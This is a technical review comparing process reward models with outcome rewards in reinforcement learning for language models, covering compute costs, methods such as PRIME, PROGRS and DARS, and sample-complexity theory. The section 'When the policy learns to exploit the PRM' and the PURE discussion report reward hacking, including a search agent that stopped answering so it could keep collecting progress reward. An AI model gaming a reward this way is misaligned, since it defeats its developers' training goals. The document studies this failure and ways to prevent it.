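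If no two rollouts share an opening, each step gets its own rollout's outcome reward, and the hidden PRM adds nothing. Sullivan and Koller find that shared openings are very common in practice. But solutions diverge as they get longer, so the estimates for later steps rest on fewer and fewer rollouts. The hidden step rewards don't help when a group's rollouts all succeed or all fail. They also measure value, so they would be higher for x = −5 in the |x| problem whenever it led to more right answers than the alternatives.

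The equivalence changes what we measure when we compare GRPO with and without a learned PRM, though it doesn't improve GRPO itself. GRPO without a PRM already provides rough step estimates at no extra cost, so the PRM has to improve on those by enough to justify its own cost.

### What is left to pay for

A developer who has an answer key and only wants to choose among solutions has little reason to buy step labels. Implicit PRMs match or beat Monte Carlo ones on this task at a small fraction of the development cost. The same may apply to reinforcement learning, where the PRIME method uses implicit PRMs as rewards, although the second model must then read every rollout, which adds computation.

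Outcome labels are now enough to train a strong verifier for finding mistakes in maths, but the extra inference it needs offsets much of the saving on labels. The TIPS verifier without extended reasoning wrote about 1,800 tokens per check. The MATH solutions in the AutoPSV experiments averaged 272 tokens, so checking one of that length would take nearly seven times as many tokens as the solution contains. A PRM that only outputs scores doesn't generate any text to check a solution.

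Training TIPS doesn't save much computation per solution either. If it made eight attempts (an assumed number) at each of its 3,200 solutions, at 1,800 tokens per attempt, it would generate about 46 million tokens. Monte Carlo labelling of the same number of solutions would take about 69 million, at the 21,626 tokens per solution that Lu and colleagues measured on MATH. TIPS saves computation mainly by needing so few solutions. Monte Carlo labelling of 197,000 solutions at the same rate would take more than 4 billion tokens.

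People still need to check whether the step judgements are sound. Fan and colleagues asked two annotators with PhD-level training to review the weaker TIPS verifier's judgements of 60 solutions. The verifier had located the first error correctly in 47 of them, and in 38 it had also explained the error accurately. A developer relying on answer checks alone would not have known about the 22 solutions where the location or explanation was wrong.

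## Does a step-level reward repay its extra compute in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a PRM has to be run on every rollout, so it saves compute only if the policy can learn from fewer rollouts. Most published speed-ups are measured in training steps or rollouts and leave out the compute the PRM uses. A rough count of FLOPs shows how large a speed-up has to be to save compute overall.

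### What scoring adds to a training step

Running a language model takes about two FLOPs per parameter for each token it reads or writes, and training on a token takes about six. These are rules of thumb, and they leave out some extra work on very long texts. For a policy with P parameters that generates T tokens in one training step, the compute is roughly:

- 2PT to generate the rollouts
- 2PT to run a reference model over them, which many methods use to keep the policy close to its starting point
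- 6PT to update the policy

Without a PRM, the step takes 10PT in total. A PRM of the policy's own size processes the T tokens once, which adds 2PT, or 20%. A 72-billion-parameter PRM used with a 7-billion-parameter policy adds about 21PT, so the step takes three times as much compute as before. Developers do use reward models of that size. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists a 72-billion-parameter reward model among the resources behind Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

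A generative verifier the same size as the policy adds 4PT, because it reads the solution and then writes T tokens of its own. Estimating the value of each step by Monte Carlo sampling during training takes the most compute. For a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step, the continuations contain as much text as 36 solutions, so they add 72PT.

Elapsed time is not proportional to compute, because the policy generates one token at a time while a PRM processes the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. Generation accounts for only 2PT of the 10PT, but it took about 75% of each training step in the experiments reported in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table assumes the same 75% and divides the other 25% evenly over the remaining 8PT.

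| What scores the rollouts | Extra FLOPs | Increase in FLOPs | Increase in elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, same size as the policy | 2PT | 20% | 6% |
| 72B PRM on a 7B policy | 21PT | 206% | 64% |
| Generative verifier, same size | 4PT | 40% | 81% |
| Monte Carlo estimates | 72PT | 720% | Up to 2,700% |

The generative verifier uses far fewer FLOPs than the 72-billion-parameter PRM but takes longer because it has to generate text. The time given for Monte Carlo is an upper limit, since a GPU generates text more efficiently in larger batches. A developer with spare machines can save time by scoring one batch while the policy generates the next.

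Some methods do without the reference model. The baseline is then 8PT, and a PRM of the policy's size adds 25% instead of 20%.

These figures also assume that the PRM reads each solution once. A careless implementation would run it separately on step 1, then on steps 1 and 2, and so on. For a fifteen-step solution, the PRM would then read eight times as much text, raising the 20% to 160%. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues found that a single pass gave nearly the same scores as separate runs, because the PRM's output at each point depends only on the text before it.

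### Answer checks can be slow too

Comparing a number with an answer key takes almost no compute, but other verifiable rewards take more. For coding problems, Cui and colleagues rewarded the policy with the share of test cases its program passed, so each program had to run on all of its tests. If a training step produced 1,024 programs with 20 one-second tests each, running the tests on 64 processor cores would take more than five minutes. The tests would use no GPU compute, but the GPUs might have to wait for them to finish.

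Some answers need a model to grade them, for example when two differently written formulas may be equal. A grader that reads only the final answer and the reference uses little compute. One that reads the whole solution and writes out its reasoning uses as much as the generative verifier in the table. Adding a small PRM to this second kind of grader raises total compute by only about 14%, because the outcome-only step already uses 14PT.

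### The break-even rule

Let B be the compute of an outcome-only run that reaches some target score. Suppose step rewards cut the number of training steps needed for that score by a factor s, and each step costs a share o more than before. The process run then costs B(1 + o)/s, plus a one-off cost F for the PRM's labels and training. It uses less compute than the outcome-only run when

F < B(1 − (1 + o)/s)

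With a 2.5-fold speed-up and an equal-sized PRM, s is 2.5 and o is 0.2. The right-hand side is then B(1 − 0.48), so the PRM saves compute overall if producing it takes less than 52% of the compute used by the outcome-only run. If s is no greater than 1 + o, the PRM never saves compute, however long the run is and however little compute the labels take. To save compute, a 72-billion-parameter PRM on a 7-billion-parameter policy would need more than a threefold speed-up, and the Monte Carlo estimates would need more than an eightfold one.

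The one-off compute can easily exceed the limit. Labelling 440,000 solutions, as many as Math-Shepherd used, and training a PRM on them takes as much compute as 3.5 million reinforcement-learning rollouts, if the solutions have ten steps and all the models are the same size. At s = 2.5 and o = 0.2, the PRM would save compute overall only if the outcome-only run were longer than about 6.8 million rollouts. The main run by Cui and colleagues had about 600,000. If the PRM were trained on a tenth as many solutions, the threshold would be about 680,000.

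A developer who can download a suitable process reward model (PRM) doesn't have to build one. Developers can also reuse a PRM across several training runs, as long as it still scores the policies' solutions accurately.

The rule also works for hours or dollars, provided that B, F and o all use the same unit. Its weak point is s, because the speed-up depends on the target score. If the outcome-only run catches up later, s shrinks towards 1 for higher targets. If it never reaches a score that the process run does, s is undefined for that target, and the developer has to decide what the extra accuracy is worth.

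### Progress as a reward

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) reports the largest speed-up, measured against a learned ORM. It introduced process advantage verifiers, which are PRMs that predict how much a step changes the chance that another policy, the prover, would reach the right answer if it tried to finish the solution. If the prover succeeds 40% of the time before a step and 60% after it, the step earns 0.2. A correct step that leaves the prover's success rate unchanged earns nothing.

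In online reinforcement learning, these verifiers were 6 times as sample-efficient as ORMs and 7% more accurate. The paper also reports a fivefold gain in compute efficiency, but for searching among solutions at test time, not for training.

An ORM also has to score every rollout, so a process verifier of the same size adds little compute to each step. With s = 6 and o close to 0, the one-off compute could reach 83% of the ORM run's total before the saving disappeared, so the advantage over an ORM probably holds at equal FLOPs. But a developer with an answer key would normally check answers with a program instead of an ORM, and the sixfold figure doesn't apply to that comparison.

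### PRIME: a PRM that learns during the run

PRIME, Cui and colleagues' method, needs no separate PRM training before the run. It uses an implicit PRM, which derives step scores from outcome labels alone, and updates it on the rollouts that the policy generates anyway. The PRM starts as a copy of the policy and at first scores every token zero. It becomes useful as it trains on the results of the answer checks.

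The researchers started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model that they had fine-tuned on worked solutions. At each training step they sampled four rollouts for each of 256 maths and coding problems and dropped problems that were too easy or too hard. The outcome-only baseline compared each rollout's reward with the average of the other three. PRIME made the same comparison and added a similar one for the step scores.

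PRIME reached the outcome-only baseline's training reward in 40% of the steps, which the paper reports as a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. But PRIME also has to run and train a second model, the PRM. The outcome-only run needed no reference model, so by the rule of thumb each of its steps takes 8PT of compute. PRIME adds 2PT to run the PRM, 2PT for the reference model that the PRM's scores depend on, and 6PT to update the PRM, for a total of 18PT. Each step therefore takes 2.25 times as much compute, so PRIME matches the baseline's reward with only 10% less compute overall. A variant that reuses the policy's own stored probabilities as the reference got similar rewards, and would use 20% less compute than the baseline if it needed the same number of steps as PRIME.

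The next table shows how many outcome-only steps would use the same FLOPs as PRIME's training steps. Scores are averages over seven maths and coding tests, on which the starting model averaged 28.8%.

| Method | Training steps | Equivalent outcome-only steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 240 | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 80 | 180 | 36.8% |
| PRIME | 160 | 360 | 36.5% |
| PRIME | 240 | 540 | 41.0% |
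| PRIME | 592 | 1,332 | 43.9% |

After about 107 steps, PRIME has used as much compute as the whole outcome-only run. Its scores at steps 80 and 160 are roughly level with the outcome-only run's, so it has no clear advantage in test accuracy at that compute budget. PRIME's later scores are much better, but the outcome-only run stopped at step 240 and might have closed some of the gap with 540 steps.

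PRIME looks better when measured by elapsed time, because the GPUs can do most of the extra work in parallel. If generation took 75% of an outcome-only step, the second model would lengthen the step by about 42%, and PRIME would reach the same training reward in roughly 57% of the time outcome-only training would take.

One comparison in the paper comes close to matching compute. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older training method, also runs and updates a second model, which predicts the future reward from each point in a solution. If that model is as large as the policy, it uses about as much compute as the implicit PRM. After 240 steps, PPO averaged 35.8% and PRIME averaged 41.0%. Using the implicit PRM to make PPO's predictions gave only 36.6%, so a developer who is already running a second model would do better to use it for step rewards. But PPO is a weak test because it also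 scored slightly below the outcome-only baseline, which uses less compute.

When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning on worked solutions, the policy improved very quickly but levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because its answers had become less varied.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) reports a smaller gain from a related method for agents. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the method matched an outcome-only baseline in 105 training steps, about half as many as the baseline needed. If its reward model takes as much compute to run and train as PRIME's, this speed-up would at best offset the extra FLOPs.

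### PURE: step rewards, answer rewards and both

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found that training a policy with rewards from a process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels worked about as well as rewarding it for correct answers. They trained the PRM on PRM800K, then used it to train the policy on 8,000 MATH problems. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Other runs used the correct-answer reward alone or combined the two rewards.

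| Reward | Average of five maths tests | AMC | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Right answers | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| Step scores | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| Both | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3% for rewarding step scores, slightly ahead of rewarding right answers, but the five scores they list average 48.3%, which ties the two. Combining the rewards did five points better, with nearly all of the gain coming from the AMC, a competition test. Judging by the scores, the AMC test seems to have had 40 problems, so the gain there would be nine problems. Across the other four tests, the combination averaged less than a point ahead of rewarding right answers alone.

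The PRM was as large as the policy, so it added 20% to 25% to the FLOPs of each step, not counting its training or the human labels. Step scores alone did not improve accuracy, so they are worse than answer checks at equal FLOPs. The combined reward may be worth the extra compute, but the evidence comes from one set of runs and mostly from one test.

PURE's main contribution was a different way of combining step scores. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the rewards that follow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that summing a PRM's scores also adds up its errors, and the policy can learn to produce the steps that the PRM overrates. The PURE paper, *Stop Summation* (2025), values a solution by its worst step instead. For example, a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 has a sum of 2.0. Adding ten trivial steps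 that score 0.95 each would raise the sum to 11.5 but leave the minimum at 0.2, so the policy would gain nothing from the padding.

### PROGRS: fewer rollouts and a larger PRM

The strongest case for step rewards at equal FLOPs comes from PROGRS, the method that let Rezaei Ravari and colleagues train on fewer rollouts. Its 7-billion-parameter PRM nearly doubled the compute per rollout because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb, an outcome-only rollout takes 15 billion FLOPs per token and a PROGRS rollout takes 29 billion. PROGRS with four rollouts per problem therefore uses about as much compute as outcome-only training with eight, and PROGRS with eight uses about as much as outcome-only training with sixteen. The researchers ran all four configurations, so their results give two comparisons at roughly equal compute, assuming equally long training.

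| Method | Rollouts per problem | Billion FLOPs per token position | MATH (500 problems) | AMC 2023 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 8 | 120 | 68.4% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| PROGRS | 4 | 116 | 74.1% | 50.3% | 23.6% | 35.7% |
| Outcome only | 16 | 240 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 18.8% | 32.0% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 232 | 74.9% | 59.0% | 22.1% | 35.1% |

PROGRS is ahead on all four tests at both budgets. The AIME results also favor it but are too noisy to be strong evidence. PROGRS therefore keeps its advantage at equal FLOPs, at least for a developer who can download the PRM, as these researchers did. It should also keep its advantage at equal elapsed time, since it needs half as many rollouts.

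Getting this result required adjusting the PRM's scores as well as having a PRM. PROGRS subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions to a problem from the score of each wrong solution. In one example, the policy was maximising a fraction and wrongly assumed that all four variables were equal. The PRM gave this solution 0.736 because its reasoning was otherwise tidy. The wrong solutions to the problem averaged 0.643, so the policy received a bonus of only 0.093.

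Without that subtraction, the eight-rollout version fell from 74.9% to 67.8% on MATH, just below outcome-only training with the same number of rollouts. Four other ways of using the same PRM, each with four rollouts, scored between 60.9% and 65.7%. All five used extra compute on a PRM and produced a worse policy than outcome-only training did with eight rollouts.

The gains were also less consistent when the policy was stronger. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and eight rollouts, PROGRS scored 81.5% on MATH, compared with 77.3% for the better outcome-only run. On the AMC, it scored 57.0%, while an outcome-only run scored 66.0%. Scoring takes relatively little compute at that size, about 20% of the policy's, but a 7-billion-parameter PRM may provide a less useful training signal for a policy as large as itself.

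### DARS: step rewards for agents

Agents take many actions before they succeed or fail, so an outcome reward gives them little information about each action. In DARS, a method from Chen and colleagues, a language model reads each finished attempt and marks which of the task's requirements each action met, broke or repaired. A program turns those marks into rewards.

The program encodes which requirements depend on which. Suppose an agent has to buy a product of a given type (lotion), size, scent and price. When it meets all four requirements, its progress is 1. If it then switches to a body wash, the type requirement drops to 0. Size and scent depend on the type, so their weights fall to 0.37 each, while price still counts in full. Progress is now (0 + 0.37 + 0.37 + 1)/4, or about 0.43, and the action's reward is the change of −0.57. In most of the experiments, each reward or penalty was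 capped at 0.3.

The baseline was GiGPO, which compares actions taken in the same situation across different rollouts but judges them by the final outcome. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with each method for 500 steps on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, and tested it on unseen games.

| Training steps | GiGPO | DARS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67.7% | 77.9% |
| 150 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
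| 200 | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| 300 | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| 400 | 86.3% | 93.4% |
| 500 | 86.9% | 96.9% |

A DARS step took 340 to 420 seconds and a GiGPO step took 270 to 400, on machines that were also doing other work. At the midpoints of those ranges, a DARS step took about 13% longer. In an earlier pair of 200-step runs, DARS reached 70% success after 75 steps and 90% after 120, while GiGPO took 85 and 145 steps. If DARS steps also took 13% longer in those runs, DARS would have reached 70% success in about the same time as GiGPO and 90% in about 6% less time.

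DARS learned faster than GiGPO but probably didn't save FLOPs overall. It needed 0.32 billion rollout tokens to reach 90%, compared with 0.35 billion for GiGPO. The compute saved would be enough for an 8-billion-parameter annotator to read about 3,300 attempts. DARS sent only failed attempts to the annotator in these runs, but early in training there were about 116 of them per step, so annotation would have used up the saving within 30 steps.

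The evidence for the higher final score is stronger. DARS took about as long to run 400 steps as GiGPO would take to run 450, and its final score of 93.4% was above every GiGPO score in the table. As the policy improved, failures fell to about 14 per step, which reduced the compute needed for annotation. DARS therefore keeps its advantage late in training at equal time, and probably at equal FLOPs. But each curve comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

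With a 7-billion-parameter policy, GiGPO already reached 98.1% on ALFWorld and DARS reached 98.6%, which left almost nothing for the extra compute to buy.

On WebShop, DARS's lead over GiGPO nearly disappeared with longer training. Both methods started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. DARS led by 70.6% to 65.6% after 150 steps, but only by 74.5% to 74.3% after 200. DARS also used a 32-billion-parameter annotator, which would have needed more than four times as much compute as the policy even if it had processed each attempt only once. It processed every attempt again after each turn, so GiGPO would have won easily at equal FLOPs.

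The researchers also continued training GiGPO-trained policies with DARS. The 7-billion-parameter policy's success rate rose by 4.2 points, but the same policy gained 2.8 points from the same number of extra GiGPO steps, so step rewards accounted for about a third of the improvement. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, they accounted for none of it. This control shows that comparing a process-trained policy only with its starting point, as many papers do, can greatly overstate the benefit of step rewards.

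Annotation cost about $0.20 per training step when a commercial model read all 128 attempts, or $40 for a 200-step run. A smaller model that the researchers trained on its annotations worked about as well. Delays could be a bigger problem than fees. In one set of runs the commercial service was so congested that a training step took 1,259 seconds, more than three times as long as a typical GiGPO step.

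### When the policy learns to exploit the PRM

A policy that trains against a fixed PRM will eventually find solutions that the PRM overrates. Cui and colleagues saw this when they froze a PRM they had trained on 500,000 extra examples. It started out accurate, but its accuracy fell as the policy changed, while the PRMs they kept updating became more accurate.

In one of the DARS experiments, Chen and colleagues trained an agent to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When they rewarded only progress towards an answer, accuracy peaked early. From training step 330, the agent made three searches for every question and never answered, so it scored 0%. It could keep most of the reward by continuing to search. When they added a reward for committing to an answer, the agent finished at 41.6%, against 39.5% for GiGPO.

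A little outcome supervision may be enough to prevent this. Cheng and colleagues found that a policy trained on step scores alone began to exploit the PRM, but mixing in a tenth as much verifiable reward kept training stable for 500 steps. This protection requires answers to check against, so developers who have none, and therefore the most use for a PRM, are also the most exposed to this kind of failure.

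A developer can instead keep the PRM up to date. Updating a PRM of the policy's size on every rollout adds another 6PT, which raises its overhead from 20% to 80% and the speed-up it needs from 1.2 to 1.8. Retraining it occasionally takes less compute per step, but each new version adds to the one-off cost. At s = 2.5 and o = 0.2, a PRM that costs a tenth of the outcome-only run to build will cost more than it saves if the developer has to build it more than five times. If each version needs new human labels, the run also has to wait for the annotators.

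### What laboratories do

DeepSeek left PRMs out of the large-scale reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. Cui and colleagues say that it had reached conclusions similar to theirs about the obstacles:

- Steps are hard to define and to judge. Reasoning doesn't divide naturally into steps, and a wrong step can still help by ruling out a dead end.
- The PRM has to keep up with the policy to prevent exploitation, but nobody can label steps fast enough to retrain it during the run.
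- Training a separate PRM requires a lot of data and compute before the main run starts.

PRIME avoids most of these problems by learning from answer checks. But it still has to train and run a second model, and its saving of 10% to 20% in FLOPs might not justify the added complexity for a laboratory that can run outcome-only training for longer. DeepSeek's decision is only indirect evidence about newer methods, because PRIME appeared at about the same time and PROGRS and DARS came later.

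In early 2025, Cui and colleagues wrote that the leading models relied mainly on verifiable outcome rewards and that their developers had not yet shown meaningful progress with step-level ones. Published methods have improved since then, but a good result with a policy of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters doesn't show whether a PRM would help a laboratory's largest model. The laboratory may have no PRM that can judge that model's reasoning, and a generative verifier as large as the model would add 40% to the compute and roughly 80% to the time.

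OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A PRM that scores reasoning has to read it, so a laboratory that withholds the chain of thought from graders couldn't use one in training, however little compute it needed. The laboratory might still be able to reward an agent's visible actions, as in DARS, as long as the annotator saw only what the agent did and what happened next.

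## What does theory say about how many samples each needs?

Measured speed-ups depend on the model, the task and the training method, so theorists ask more generally how many rollouts a good method would need in the worst case. Outcome supervision seems to need more than process supervision, because it gives the learner only one number for all H steps of an attempt, where H is the horizon. When a ten-step solution fails, any of the ten steps could be at fault.

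But a learner can compare rollouts. Suppose a task has two steps, A or B and then C or D, and each choice adds a fixed amount to the total reward. A–C earns 0.7, A–D earns 0.4 and B–C earns 0.5. Choosing D instead of C lowers the reward by 0.3, so B–D should earn 0.2, even if it never appears in the data. The learner can find the best pair even though it can't tell how much of the 0.7 came from A and how much from C.

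This works only if the data contain the relevant steps. Coverage describes how well the training data contain what the final policy will do, and theorists measure it at two levels:

- Step coverage compares how often the final policy and the data-collecting policy take a given step in a given situation. It is the largest ratio of the first frequency to the second.
- Trajectory coverage is the same ratio for complete rollouts, which theorists call trajectories.

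A low ratio means good coverage. Suppose the data come from a policy that picks between two options with equal probability at every step, while the best policy always picks the correct one. Each correct step appears in half the rollouts, so the step ratio is 2 at any horizon H. The fully correct solution appears once in 2^H rollouts, so the trajectory ratio is 1,024 at H = 10 and about 10^30 at H = 100.

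### Step rewards that add up to the outcome

Many theorists had assumed that outcome supervision depends on trajectory coverage, which would make it hopeless for long tasks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that step coverage is enough under certain conditions. Their method turns outcome labels into step rewards:

1. Split the outcome-labelled rollouts into two halves.
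2. On the first half, find the step rewards whose sum best matches each rollout's total.
3. Use these fitted rewards to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards satisfy this bound for every policy π:

|J_fit(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C(π) × log(|R|/δ) / n)

J(π) is the average total reward of policy π under the true reward function, and J_fit(π) is its average under the fitted rewards. C(π) is the step coverage ratio for π, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and n is the number of outcome-labelled rollouts. The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the total reward lies between 0 and 1.

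Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel in the data but not under a new policy. The rewards might be too high for some beginnings and too low for their usual endings, yet still match every total. The proof limits this problem by considering the many beginnings that can lead to the same state and the many endings that can follow it. If the errors on those beginnings varied widely, the errors on the endings could not cancel them all. The cancellation therefore carries over to any policy that passes through well-covered states, and step coverage limits how often a new policy can reach poorly covered ones.

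Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors can be large. Under their bound, the number of rollouts that guarantees an error below ε is proportional to H³/ε², where H is the number of steps in the task. H³ is 1,000 for a ten-step task and a million for a 100-step task. Because this is an upper limit, outcome supervision may need fewer rollouts, but a guarantee with a factor of a million in it does little to help a developer choose between the two methods.

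### Advantages and values

Jia and colleagues also studied two step scores that developers estimate by sampling continuations. The Q-value, which soft Monte Carlo labels estimate, is the expected reward if a given policy finishes the solution after a particular step. The advantage, used in the progress rewards described earlier, is the Q-value minus the expected reward just before the step. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy are sound step rewards, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy.

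In an invented example, a solver first chooses between geometry and algebra. Geometry succeeds 70% of the time however the solver continues. Algebra has two continuations, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that always fails. The scores come from a policy that chooses at random at both steps, so it succeeds 55% of the time from the start and 40% of the time after choosing algebra.

| Route | True success rate | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
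|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 70% | 0.70 + 0.70 = 1.40 | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |
| Algebra, good continuation | 80% | 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 | −0.15 + 0.40 = 0.25 |

Q-values favour geometry because they count a promising start again at every later step. The advantages add up to each route's improvement over the random policy (70 − 55 = 15 points and 80 − 55 = 25 points), so they rank the routes correctly. This supports rewarding progress, but the guarantee requires accurate advantages for every step a policy might take, and estimation errors can add up over H steps. The guarantee also doesn't account for the compute needed to sample the continuations.

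### One extra factor of H

Ren and Xie (June 2026) worked out how much of the polynomial factor is unavoidable in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They give a method that needs about H⁴/ε² outcome-labelled rollouts when coverage is good, and prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier work found that step rewards require at least H³/ε².

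The extra factor of H applies to the number of rollouts needed to reach a given error. With the same number of rollouts, outcome supervision has an error only √H times as large as process supervision, because error falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. At H = 10, outcome supervision takes ten times the rollouts to reach the same error, or has 3.2 times the error with the same number of rollouts. At H = 100, those factors are 100 and ten.

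Ren and Xie let the total reward rise to H, while Jia and colleagues cap it at 1, so their powers of H are not directly comparable, and this method's H⁴ doesn't make it worse than the earlier method with H³. The H³ for step rewards is also only a lower bound, so the gap is exactly one factor of H only if some method reaches that bound.

A bigger reservation is that Ren and Xie's worst case depends on noise. It is a chain of H steps with two actions at each, and there is no uncertainty about where the actions lead. All the difficulty comes from combining H rewards into one label, and that label has to be noisy. With exact totals, H + 1 well-chosen rollouts would be enough to work out which action is better at every step, just as three rollouts were enough in the A–D example. An answer check is not noisy in this way, since it always returns the same result for the same solution. But that result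 isn't a sum of step rewards either, which causes a different problem.

### When every step has to be right

Ren and Xie proved that outcome rewards can require far more samples when a task succeeds only if every step succeeds. Even with a step coverage ratio of at most 2, any method needs at least 2^(H−2) outcome-labelled rollouts to guarantee an average shortfall below 1/8. That is 256 at H = 10 and about 3 × 10^29 at H = 100.

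The task resembles a combination lock with H two-way switches. Nearly every random attempt fails, and the solver learns almost nothing from a failure about which switches were wrong. If someone labelled every switch in one attempt, the solver could open the lock on the next try by flipping the wrong ones. Labels that stop at the first mistake, like those in PRM800K, would help much less with a fixed set of random attempts, because most attempts go wrong within the first few switches. They would work well if the solver could use each label before trying again, since every failed attempt would show the correct position of at least one more switch.

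The lock has excellent step coverage, but it doesn't contradict the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because the theorem applies only when the step rewards add up to the outcome. Assigning the whole reward to the last step would meet this requirement, but the state would then have to record all the earlier steps, since they determine whether the last one earns the reward. Two rollouts would share a final state only if they had made all the same choices, so step coverage would become as poor as trajectory coverage.

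Language models are in much the same position, because the state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step coverage essentially reduces to trajectory coverage when a model is trained token by token. Their bound still holds, but it can become too large to be useful. Worst-case guarantees for step rewards also depend on coverage, so the theorem is then little help in predicting which method would do better in practice.

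Pretrained policies also choose correct steps much more often than a coin toss would. If each step is right 90% of the time and one mistake ruins the solution, 35% of ten-step solutions succeed, but about one in 38,000 solutions with 100 steps does. At 99% per step, 37% of the 100-step solutions succeed. These theorems also concern a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning normally samples fresh rollouts as the policy improves, so coverage can improve during the run.

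### How far back an outcome can be traced

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many outcomes it takes to detect that an early step was bad. Later steps make a bad early step harder to detect, because some solutions recover from it and others fail for unrelated reasons. This brings the success rates after good and bad steps closer together.

Let t be the position of the step, and let Δ² measure how different the good and bad versions are immediately after it. The contraction rate η, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of that difference that can survive each later step. To keep the combined rate of false alarms and missed errors below ε, a test needs at least this many outcomes:

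n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

The number of samples needed to detect a bad step grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow it. The critical horizon is the furthest distance from the outcome at which n samples could still reveal a bad step, roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η). With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps at η = 0.9 but only 32 at η = 0.7. Doubling the number of outcomes at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

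This result is about detecting a bad step, not about the quality of the final policy. A step beyond the critical horizon is hard to detect because it hardly changes the chance of success. With a million outcomes, the formula implies a change of at most about 0.05 percentage points. Missing such a step barely lowers the current policy's final-answer accuracy, although it could still leave an error in the reasoning trace. The step could also matter more later if the policy got better at the steps that follow.

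Emadi argues that sampling more continuations from the same point helps only to a limited extent because their outcomes are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, any number of continuations is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones. In a test with a language model on GSM8K, the correlation was about 0.49, so the benefit levelled off at roughly two independent continuations. This limit may not apply to ordinary Monte Carlo labelling, because once the text so far is fixed, separately sampled continuations are independent, and more of them give a better estimate of that text's value.

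### Where to put the checks

Checking an intermediate step leaves fewer steps between an earlier step and the evidence about it. Emadi proves that if every step weakens this evidence equally, evenly spaced checks are best for the step that is hardest to evaluate. If some steps weaken it more than others, each check should come as late as the sample budget allows, which puts more checks where the evidence weakens fastest. The number of checks must grow at least as fast as H/log H, almost in proportion to the number of steps H, to avoid an exponential sample requirement.

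Emadi's budget formula multiplies the minimum number of rollouts by the cost of each one, including its checks. The table applies it with η = 0.9 and assumes that each check costs as much as ten rollouts. Only the ratios within a column matter, because the figures leave out a factor shared by every schedule.

| Intermediate checks | Relative cost, 20 steps | Relative cost, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
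| None | 8 | 37,649 |
| Every tenth step | 32 | 261 |
| Every fifth step | 52 | 323 |
| Every step | 212 | 1,101 |

At these prices, outcome supervision is cheapest for 20 steps. For 100 steps, checking every tenth step costs about a quarter as much as checking every step, and outcome supervision costs over 140 times as much as checking every tenth step. Sparse checks may save less when people do them, because judging whether a solution is still correct at step 10 probably requires reading the first nine steps too.

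Emadi places this setting outside the theorem of Jia and colleagues because coverage gets exponentially worse as the horizon grows. The exponential result also depends on η staying below 1. Emadi tested the predicted decay on synthetic chains built with a known η, and the close match confirms the formula but doesn't show how quickly evidence fades in a language model's reasoning. Emadi's *The Critical Horizon* is a single-author preprint, and its code and data are due to be released only once it is accepted.

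### The n/log n ratio

Guo (2026) claims a smaller gap in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. The claim is about training a verifier to recognise correct solutions, not training a policy. For solutions with n steps, Guo claims that training takes about n/ln n times as many examples with outcome labels as with step labels. That is 4.3 times as many for ten steps, 6.7 for 20 and 21.7 for 100.

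The ratio applies only if different solvers can produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps. This condition, which Guo calls chain non-redundancy, probably holds for most language models. If it fails, the final answer already contains the information step labels would add, so the advantage disappears.

The 6.7-fold gap is the formula's prediction for 20 steps, although one remark in the thesis describes it as measured. The reported measurement is 4.8 ± 0.3, on MATH solutions averaging 14.3 steps. For that length, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.4, or 4.1 after an adjustment for errors in the human labels. The measurement is consistent with the theory, but a measurement at one average length can't show that the ratio grows as n/ln n.

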